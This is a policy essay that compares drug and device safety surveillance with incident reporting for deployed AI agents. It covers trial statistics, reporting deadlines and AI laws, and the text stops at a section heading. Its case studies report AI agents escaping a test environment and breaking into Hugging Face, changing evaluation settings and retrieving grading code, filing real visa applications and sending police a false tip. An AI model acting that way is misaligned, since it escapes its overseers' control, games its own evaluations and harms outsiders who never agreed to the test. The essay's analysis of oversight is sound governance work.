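# Drug and Device Safety Surveillance as a Model for Monitoring Deployed AI Agents

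## Why medicines are watched after approval, and why agents invite the comparison

Drug safety surveillance means finding out what harm a medicine does once ordinary patients are taking it. Its technical name is pharmacovigilance. *WHODrug*, an account of the drug dictionary behind international monitoring, defines this as the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of adverse reactions and other medicine-related problems. Medical devices have a parallel system called post-market surveillance. Both exist because regulators must license products on incomplete evidence. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence, and the proposal now extends to AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and accounts, with limited human direction. The case for copying medicine starts from the fact that testing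 before sale can establish less than most people assume.

### The life of a medicine

Researchers first study a candidate drug's chemistry in the laboratory and test it for toxicity in animals. In the United States, the developer then sends the results, manufacturing details and a plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines. The FDA has 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold.

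Three phases of trials follow. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives their usual size and length. Phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers use it to learn how much of the drug a body can tolerate. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred people who have the disease and lasts up to two years. It is too small to show whether the drug works, but it adds safety data and helps researchers design the next trial. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It tests for benefit and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% of those get past phase 2, and 25–30% of those get past phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases.

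Throughout, investigators record adverse events, which are harmful occurrences during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. A patient who breaks a leg in a car crash during a trial has had an adverse event. The definition is deliberately broad because nobody can tell, when recording an event, whether the drug caused it.

If the results are good, the developer applies for approval. The FDA's guide still lists two large controlled trials for this, but the agency made one trial the default in 2026. BioPharma Dive reported that the change would come with a bigger effort to collect data after approval, and that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had already reached the market on one pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study. When there is less evidence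 before a medicine goes on sale, more of the learning comes from patients who take it afterwards.

The last stage is monitored use. Patients and clinicians report suspected harms, as do manufacturers, who are legally required to. The regulator searches large collections of health records, and researchers may run phase 4 trials in several thousand more people. Based on what it learns, the regulator can withdraw the drug or change its label, the approved document that states what the drug is for, how to use it and its known risks. *Step 5*, the FDA's guide to this stage, says it is "impossible" to have complete safety information at the time of approval.

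### What trials miss

The basic quantity here is exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred, measured in patients treated for a drug and tasks run for an agent. Before approval, a drug's exposure is small. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023 and counted everyone who had received at least one dose, including healthy volunteers. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Across all 498, the yearly median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 from 2017. For comparison, *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, an earlier study of the same kind, cites a median of 1,480 for successful British applications in the late 1980s.

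Trial participants also differ from the patients who take a medicine after approval. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that trials tend to leave out younger and older people, people with other illnesses and people taking other medicines. Trials therefore test very few drug combinations. A harm that occurs only when two drugs are taken together will not appear in a trial that admits only patients taking one, however many enrol.

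Follow-up is also short, although patients may take medicines for chronic use for decades. An international guideline in use since 1995 covers medicines for long-term treatment of diseases that are not life-threatening. It recommends studying at least 1,000 people in total, with 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues point out that the guideline gives no rationale for these thresholds. Only 83 of the 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use met the six-month standard, and 113 met the one-year standard. Poor documentation may explain part of the shortfall, because the public assessment reports gave no six-month figure for 57 of the 154. Among 101 orphan medicines for chronic use, one met the six-month standard and seven met the one-year standard.

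### The rule of three

Suppose a trial ends and no participant has suffered some particular harm. How common could the harm still be? Write p for the true probability that any one user suffers it and n for the number of users in the trial. If the cases are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

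(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of trials with n people would include at least one case.

The FDA's range for phase 3 trials tops out at 3,000 participants. If a trial of that size records no cases of a harm, the upper bound on the harm's rate is 3/3,000, so the trial cannot exclude a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000. At that rate, 2,000 people would be injured if two million took the drug. The same trial would have about a three in four chance of recording no cases of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that all 3,000 participants received the drug. If half of them took a placebo, the bound rises to 3/1,500, or 1 in 500.

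The figures for real medicines are worse. The median orphan medicine was studied in 333 people, which gives a bound of about 1 in 111. For harms that take a year to develop, only people treated for a year count, and a drug that just meets the guideline has 100 of them. Such a harm could affect 3 in 100 long-term users without a single case appearing before approval.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that investigators would have noticed the harm. The methods paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" reported for a trial to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, add that studies often define safety outcomes less precisely than measures of benefit, which makes misclassification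 more likely and can hide a real effect. The rule also doesn't help with harms that are common even without the drug. Some participants in a large trial will have heart attacks whatever they take, and detecting a small increase over that background rate requires many more people than detecting a harm that otherwise never happens.

### Thalidomide

Modern reporting systems grew out of the thalidomide disaster, which had little to do with the small number of people in trials. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the drug as a sedative in 1957, and it soon became a popular remedy for morning sickness, although the company had not tested it in pregnant women. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe until it was banned in November 1961.

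That year an Australian doctor, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations had affected as many as 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018, *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*). In Germany, a Dr Lenz independently raised the same suspicion. McBride's letter is a good example of what drug safety specialists call a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate but is not proof. By then many children had already been harmed. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the worldwide toll at at least 10,000 children born with malformations, about 5,000 of them in West Germany.

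Thalidomide harmed one in five exposed pregnancies, so a study of just fifteen such pregnancies would have had a 96% chance of including at least one malformed baby. The drug got through because its trials included no pregnant women, so the rule of three could not give an upper bound on the risk to pregnancies. Adding more volunteers who were not pregnant would not have revealed the harm.

Governments responded to thalidomide by tightening approval and by monitoring drugs after it. The United States had largely escaped the harm because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had doubts about the drug. In 1962 it began to require evidence that a drug works, in addition to evidence that it is safe. Britain introduced the Yellow Card in 1964, a standard form on which a doctor could report a suspected reaction. In 1968 ten countries founded the World Health Organization's programme for pooling such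 reports, which had 165 members by 2019. Doctors had published warnings about drugs since the chloroform deaths of the 1840s, but according to Fornasier and colleagues, spontaneous reporting (unsolicited reports of suspected harm) became systematic and regulated after thalidomide.

### Agents and their tests

If a customer asks an AI agent to get a refund, the agent might search the customer's email for the receipt, log in to the shop's website, fill in the form and write to the bank. Each step acts on the world, and a wrong one can delete a file or send money to a stranger. An agent's developer is the organisation that builds it, and its deployer is the organisation, often a different one, that puts it to use.

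Before release, developers run capability evaluations, which test what a system can do, including things it should not do. These evaluations resemble clinical trials in that they follow a protocol, use a limited sample of cases and end in a release decision. The resemblance is even closer in health care. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with tests of the underlying model, then of the finished product, and often ends in silent trials, clinical pilots or a staged rollout before everyone gets access.

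The same arithmetic also applies to agents. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its serious failure rate at 3 in 10,000. If it then runs 10 million tasks a day, its developer cannot exclude 3,000 serious failures a day. The true number might be zero, but lowering the upper bound to one a day would take 30 million test tasks without a serious failure, as many tasks as the agent runs in three days of ordinary use. No test programme is likely to run tasks as fast as deployment does, and this seems the best single reason to collect evidence from deployment.

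All of this assumes that the test tasks are a random draw from the tasks users will set, under the same conditions. If they aren't, 3/n bounds only the failure rate on the test, and the failure rate in use remains unknown, much as thalidomide's effects in pregnancy remained unknown after its trials.

There is some evidence that the assumption fails for agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events and compares them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agent security. The test cases cover three of the twelve "surfaces", as the registry calls them, that appear in the records. An attacker triggers every test case, but the registry contains 92 safety failures with no adversary. InjecAgent's designers set out to study attacks, so this narrowness is hardly a fault, but a perfect score on it would give no evidence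 that an agent avoids failures like those 92. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which tried to reproduce publicly reported agent incidents, found that most of the harm in real use came from incidents without an attacker.

Neither catalogue shows how often agents fail, because both depend on public accounts. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* acknowledges that its collection probably over-represents the kinds of incident that people write about. (An incident, the AI counterpart of an adverse event, is an event in which a system's behaviour caused harm or crossed a set limit.) The catalogues do show that ordinary use produces kinds of failure that a popular style of test leaves out. That supports watching agents after release as well as testing them, but it is less clear whether field evidence could ever replace evaluations.

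### Who proposed the comparison

The first proposals to treat algorithms like medicines mostly concerned approval. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects several, including Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" and a call for drug-style trials from Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell. It also quotes opponents Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who thought an approval regime would bring technological stagnation.

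Peter Embí, a specialist in medical informatics, shifted attention to what happens after release. Healthcare Innovation reports that he recalled a research meeting where the question came up of how to deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. He answered that something akin to pharmacovigilance would be important, "namely algorithmovigilance", and published the idea in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. In a talk to a US government advisory committee, Embí (2024) defined the word as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. He argued, as quoted by the Regenstrief Institute, that an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the way people interact with it, so a beneficial tool can start to do harm. This is again the problem that conditions of use differ from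 conditions of testing. But Embí was talking about clinical algorithms, and the word has largely stayed in medicine. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* calls it an established term and still defines it as the monitoring of AI-driven health care.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts to examine how FDA oversight of the riskiest medical devices might apply to foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. Its main proposal was an approval gate, but it also recommended that developers and deployers disclose incidents and near misses (events that could readily have become incidents), and that an ombudsman take complaints. The institute saw a difficulty with the analogy because the FDA judges a device for a narrow use, which a foundation model doesn't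 have.

AI Now gave that difficulty more weight a year later. It called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and argued that the approach works best for a finished application with a known purpose, since nobody can list in advance all the harms a base model might cause. Only some agents fit that description. One that only processes refunds for one shop does, but one with a browser, a bank login and open-ended instructions has most of the base model's generality. AI Now also argued that the FDA's power, and its record of using it successfully, drop significantly once a product is on the market, which ought to worry anyone who wants to copy the monitoring half of the system.

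Balendran and colleagues produced the most detailed adaptation of drug safety practices to AI. They proposed an AI counterpart for each of five practices: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard data, causality assessment and the publication of known harms. They thought the lessons might apply beyond health care, but their specific proposals concern AI in hospitals and clinics, where a patient and a clinician are usually present to notice when something goes wrong. An agent working overnight in a company's accounts may have nobody present to notice its mistakes.

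Since then, others have extended the idea to general-purpose AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI, noting that the phrase comes from medicine. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts pharmacovigilance to the continuous monitoring of frontier systems. But the slow harms it lists, such as dependency and loss of skills, come more from people's long-term use of AI than from an agent's own actions. There is little groundwork for monitoring agents. Drawing on consultations with 23 experts, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) concluded that existing forms of incident reporting do not adequately capture agent incidents, and that no standard yet exists for reporting agents' security failures.

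## Who must report a harm, what counts and how fast

A US drug company that learns someone died after taking its medicine must tell the FDA within 15 days, unless the label already lists that fatal reaction. This applies even if the company doesn't think the drug was responsible. Legislators have begun to write similar duties for AI developers, some with three-day deadlines. But the AI duties cover far fewer kinds of event, and most of the best-known agent incidents of 2026 either fell outside them or were unclear cases.

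### Medicines on sale

The 15-day rule, in section 314.80 of the FDA's regulations, covers events that are both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts a patient in hospital or prolongs a hospital stay, causes significant or lasting disability, or causes a birth defect. An event that needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes can also count as serious. An event is unexpected if the current label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer form of it. For example, if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the reaction is unexpected.

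The 15 days run from when the company first receives the information. To file a case, the company needs an identifiable patient, someone who reported the event, a suspect drug and the event itself. If it learns anything new about the case, it has another 15 days to report it. Most other events, including minor ones and those already on the label, go into periodic reports, filed quarterly for three years after approval and annually after that. So the test of "serious and unexpected" mainly determines which reports must arrive quickly. Under the regulation, filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the event.

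Under European Union Directive 2001/83/EC, a company has 15 days to report any serious suspected reaction, whether or not the label lists it, and 90 days to report a non-serious one that occurred in the EU.

Doctors and patients in the United States mostly have no duty to report harm from a medicine, though they can do so through the FDA's MedWatch programme. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven American reporting systems as possible models for AI and found that drug and device safety both combine compulsory reports from manufacturers with voluntary reports from everyone else. When a doctor voluntarily tells the manufacturer about a suspected reaction, the manufacturer's own reporting deadline starts to run.

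### Devices and malfunctions

Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, device manufacturers have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They have five working days if an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals and nursing homes must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

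Manufacturers have for years also had to report some near misses. They must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. For example, if an infusion pump starts to deliver ten times the set dose and a nurse disconnects it before the patient is harmed, the manufacturer must still report the malfunction to the FDA. The EU's device regulation has a similar effect because it defines a serious incident as one that led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious decline in health.

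### Trials

The duty to report starts before a medicine goes on sale. Section 312.32 of the FDA's regulations requires the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, to report a trial participant's serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days if there is evidence of a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The deadline is seven days if the unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening. No approved label exists yet, so "unexpected" normally means the event is missing from the investigator's brochure, a summary of what the sponsor knows about the drug. The causal test is stricter than after approval, partly because many trial participants are already very ill and some will die whatever they take.

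Sponsors must also send these reports to every investigator testing the drug under their supervision, so that doctors at one hospital learn of a death at another. The rule also covers findings from animal and laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people.

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reaction to a medicine on sale | 15 days, if unexpected | 15 days, expected or not |
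| Other reactions to a medicine on sale | Periodic reports | 90 days, if non-serious and in the EU |
| Death or serious injury involving a device | 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | 15 days, or 10 for a death or unanticipated serious decline in health |
| Device event that poses an urgent public danger | 5 working days | 2 days |
| Unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction in a trial | 7 days | 7 days |
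| Other unexpected serious reaction in a trial | 15 days | 15 days |

### Where medical reports go

US reports on drugs and therapeutic biologics, including reports of medication errors, go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and its successor, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, holds reports of harm after vaccination. Anyone can file a VAERS report, and a 1986 law requires health workers to report certain listed events. MAUDE, the device database, combines mandatory reports from manufacturers, importers and hospitals with voluntary reports from clinicians and patients.

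Europe's equivalent for medicines is EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency runs. It has one module for reactions to medicines on sale and another for reactions in trials. The public can search at least part of each of these systems, with patients' identities removed, so outside researchers can look for patterns that the regulator or the manufacturer has missed.

### What AI law requires

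The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These developers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

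Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and sets reporting deadlines in days. Article 72 requires the same providers to collect data on how their systems perform in use. Both articles depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, whether an agent counts as high-risk will depend on what it is used for, and acting with little supervision will not be enough to qualify it.

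For both duties, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition omits the words "might have led", which bring near misses into the EU's device law.

A code of practice fills in some of what Article 55 leaves open. Developers who sign it agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harms within fifteen. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that signatories must also consider near misses when they identify risks, update their reports on a model or reassess their safety framework, but don't have to report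 near misses to anyone.

The main American duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers, who train models with very large amounts of computing power, to report a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
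- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both laws use essentially the same definition but set a shorter deadline.

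| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Developers who signed | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
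| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Essentially California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Essentially California's | 72 hours | State authorities |
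| US federal practices | Organisations that train or evaluate agents, voluntarily | Control incident or near miss | None binding | NIST, NSA and CISA |

The AI rules require reports about as quickly as the medical ones do. Their 15-day and 10-day limits match those for medicines and devices, and their 72-hour limit matches the one Gailmard and colleagues found in European law on data breaches and American law on cyberattacks. But the AI rules cover a much narrower range of harms. A drug company must report a single unexpected hospital admission, while California's AI law has no category for a financial loss below $1 billion. If an agent emptied a thousand people's bank accounts, the law would probably not require a report.

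Less information about AI incidents becomes public, too. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, and the AI Act doesn't provide for routine publication of individual reports. Hennis describes a report that OpenAI filed with the Commission after its agents took over a little-used German wiki. The Commission confirmed it had the report but would not say when it arrived or which article it came under, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it on time.

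The American AI laws also leave out deployers. Device law puts duties on hospitals because they see the injury first, and a business that runs an agent is in a similar position. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, once those rules apply. The United States has not settled the question, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that agents built on models anyone can download urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released a worm like that, a reporting duty on frontier developers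 might never apply.

### Control incidents and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and uses the word for both events that caused harm and near misses. The most precise official definition so far is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), published by three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting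 the task or keeping humans in charge of it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If an agent tries to log in to a stranger's server and a firewall blocks it, that would presumably count.

An event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the organisation and involves no hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. The category is therefore far wider than the "serious incident" of EU law or the "critical safety incident" of state laws. A press release four days later (NSA, 2026) made the definition slightly less clear by describing control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company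 might read that wording as excluding an escape confined to its own network.

The definition is less suited to tracking harm than "adverse event" because it depends on who directed the action. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending a customer's savings to a thief, the agencies would not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident, because an attacker directed it. The distinction helps engineers, since the two kinds of failure need different repairs, but the customer loses the money either way. The reporter also has to find out who instructed the agent before classifying the event. For approved drugs, the law deliberately leaves questions of cause until after the report is filed.

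### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In OpenAI's account, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers on July 19, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

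OpenAI published a technical report, let METR investigate and notified the EU. Matias and Zhang write that other developers then quickly searched their own firms and identified similar incidents there that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Because one company's account prompted these searches, the case is a strong argument for passing reports on to other developers, as trial sponsors must do with other investigators.

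California's law, SB 53, did not require a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the break-in fell below the law's threshold. Two of the law's four categories require death or bodily injury, and nobody died or was injured. The damage was also far from catastrophic. The category for deception is more arguable, because the agents had subverted controls and the law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception, which a hacking test isn't. But someone would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

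OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state sued the company over the attack, which SB 53 had not required anyone to report. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

The European position is no clearer. Fischer and Presta note that the break-in arguably caused none of the four harms that make an incident serious under the AI Act. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. However the Act is read, OpenAI had reason to report the break-in because it has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious breaches. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient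 and opened an investigation. Formal proceedings had apparently not started by early December, when Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, described them as planned.

The break-in is easy to classify as a control incident because nobody told the agents to leave the test environment, and they defeated the measures meant to keep them there. The commands on OpenAI's own computers would qualify even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. But the federal practices are voluntary, and the agencies published them three months later.

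### The visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy would not load, so the model used the real form on the department's public website. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

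No binding AI rule seems to have required that report. The applications killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and damaged no property. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident. That seems right, although someone might dispute whether 20 unprocessed forms are "significant".

Medical law's definition of seriousness also fits this case poorly, because it depends on injury to a patient. The test for device malfunctions adapts better, since a regulator could ask what would be likely to happen if a model again mistook a live website for a practice copy. The error would waste some officials' time if it involved visa forms, but it could do serious harm on a bank's payment page or in a hospital's prescription system. That is a reason to report the visa episode even though it hurt nobody, and the test wouldn't require a report of every stray click.

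The term "unexpected" is harder to apply to AI agents. A harm from a medicine is unexpected if it is not on the label, but general-purpose agents have no approved list of known harms. A developer could publish such a list, and regulators could use it to sort reports. Until then, every kind of failure is unexpected in the legal sense.

Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows that a deadline achieves little by itself. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. A 72-hour limit that runs from discovery would have shortened the wait only by days, because most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew what the model had done. Drug law has the same weakness, but it also requires companies to have written surveillance procedures and to promptly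 review whatever information they receive. The nearest AI counterpart is the monitoring duty in Article 72, which does not yet apply.

Some delays come after a harm is discovered. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A deadline and a named recipient would both have helped.

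### Harm during testing

The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both happened during tests. In drug development, a duty to report would still exist, because reporting begins with the first human trial. Most AI rules don't make clear whether such a duty applies during testing. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but it doesn't exclude "testing in real world conditions". For high-risk systems, serious incidents during such testing must be reported. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and a court would have to decide whether it covers a laboratory test that accidentally escapes onto the internet. American state law has no general exclusion for testing, but its categories of harm are so narrow that the question rarely comes up.

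The gap covers a lot of use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these give the developer's view of what might happen rather than a record of actual incidents.

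The case for reporting is, if anything, stronger in AI testing than in drug trials. People in a drug trial have agreed to take part and are watched by doctors, whereas Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to be part of a test. An outsider may not even know that a test has reached it until the developer says so. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices focus mainly on training and evaluation, and they advise developers to set up reporting channels for affected outsiders, but following these practices is voluntary for now.

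### Start narrow or start wide

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, makes seven recommendations in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). It would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source, and rules on what data developers must preserve. It would try out safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Finally, it would require developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up to confirm the fixes were made and a way to share the lessons across the industry.

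The public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as its main sign of important gaps in the existing reporting duties. This evidence is not conclusive, since a confidential report to a regulator could have worked without the public hearing of it. The Hugging Face case supports GovAI better, because the state itself said that its threshold had not been met.

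Gailmard and colleagues, writing a year earlier, recommended starting with a short list of clearly defined, severe events. They argued that broad criteria bring in inconsistent, low-priority reports, which can overwhelm an agency and hide the real threats, and that vague duties may discourage companies from taking part. Core developers would have to report severe events, while users and businesses could report anything else voluntarily. Legislators would require regular reviews and widen the list as the agency gained capacity. They cited California's data breach law, which the state has amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

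The two positions are closer than they look. Gailmard and colleagues would start with safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches that pose a clear public or systemic risk. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description, so their "narrow" rule would probably have covered it, though California's law did not. California's law is narrow in a different and worse way, because in most cases the duty to report depends on how much damage was done. In a break-in like this one, the same fault in the developer's controls could lead to no injuries or many, depending on which computers the agents happened to reach.

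They do disagree about near misses. GovAI would require companies to report them, while Gailmard and colleagues would mostly rely on voluntary reports. It is reasonable to worry about the number of reports. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to design their security assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If that is right, a duty to report every near miss could produce more reports than a small agency can handle, making it hard to pick out another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

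As a compromise, developers could report at two speeds, as in drug reporting. They could report severe control incidents, and near misses likely to cause serious harm if repeated, within days, and send counts and short descriptions of the rest each quarter. This would keep small failures from crowding out urgent reports while still recording them, since they may show a pattern only in bulk. Developers would need an agreed severity scale so that they classify the same near miss the same way. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the areas for future work.

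## Why most harms go unreported, and what raises the number

Reporting rules only work if somebody notices a harm, suspects the product and files a report. In medicine, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions never reached the official reporting system. Under-reporting could be even worse for AI agents, because the people they harm may not know that an agent was involved. However, developers could reduce it by logging every step an agent takes and searching the logs later.

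### How large the gap is

The studies in Hazell and Shakir's review looked intensively for drug reactions in a particular patient group, then checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported. This spread makes the true number hard to estimate from reports. If exactly 94% of reactions to every drug went unreported, a regulator could multiply the count by 17 and get a fair estimate. With the spread in the review, ten reports might represent 55 reactions or 500.

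Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches in sheets. Hospitals are very unlikely to overlook this reaction, yet Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the 674 episodes that occurred there in six years. But low reporting rates aren't inevitable. The same review cites an Australian hospital study in which 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had reports on file.

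Device harms seem to go unreported too. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered a harm involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely across the surveys, so these averages are rough.

### Why clinicians don't report

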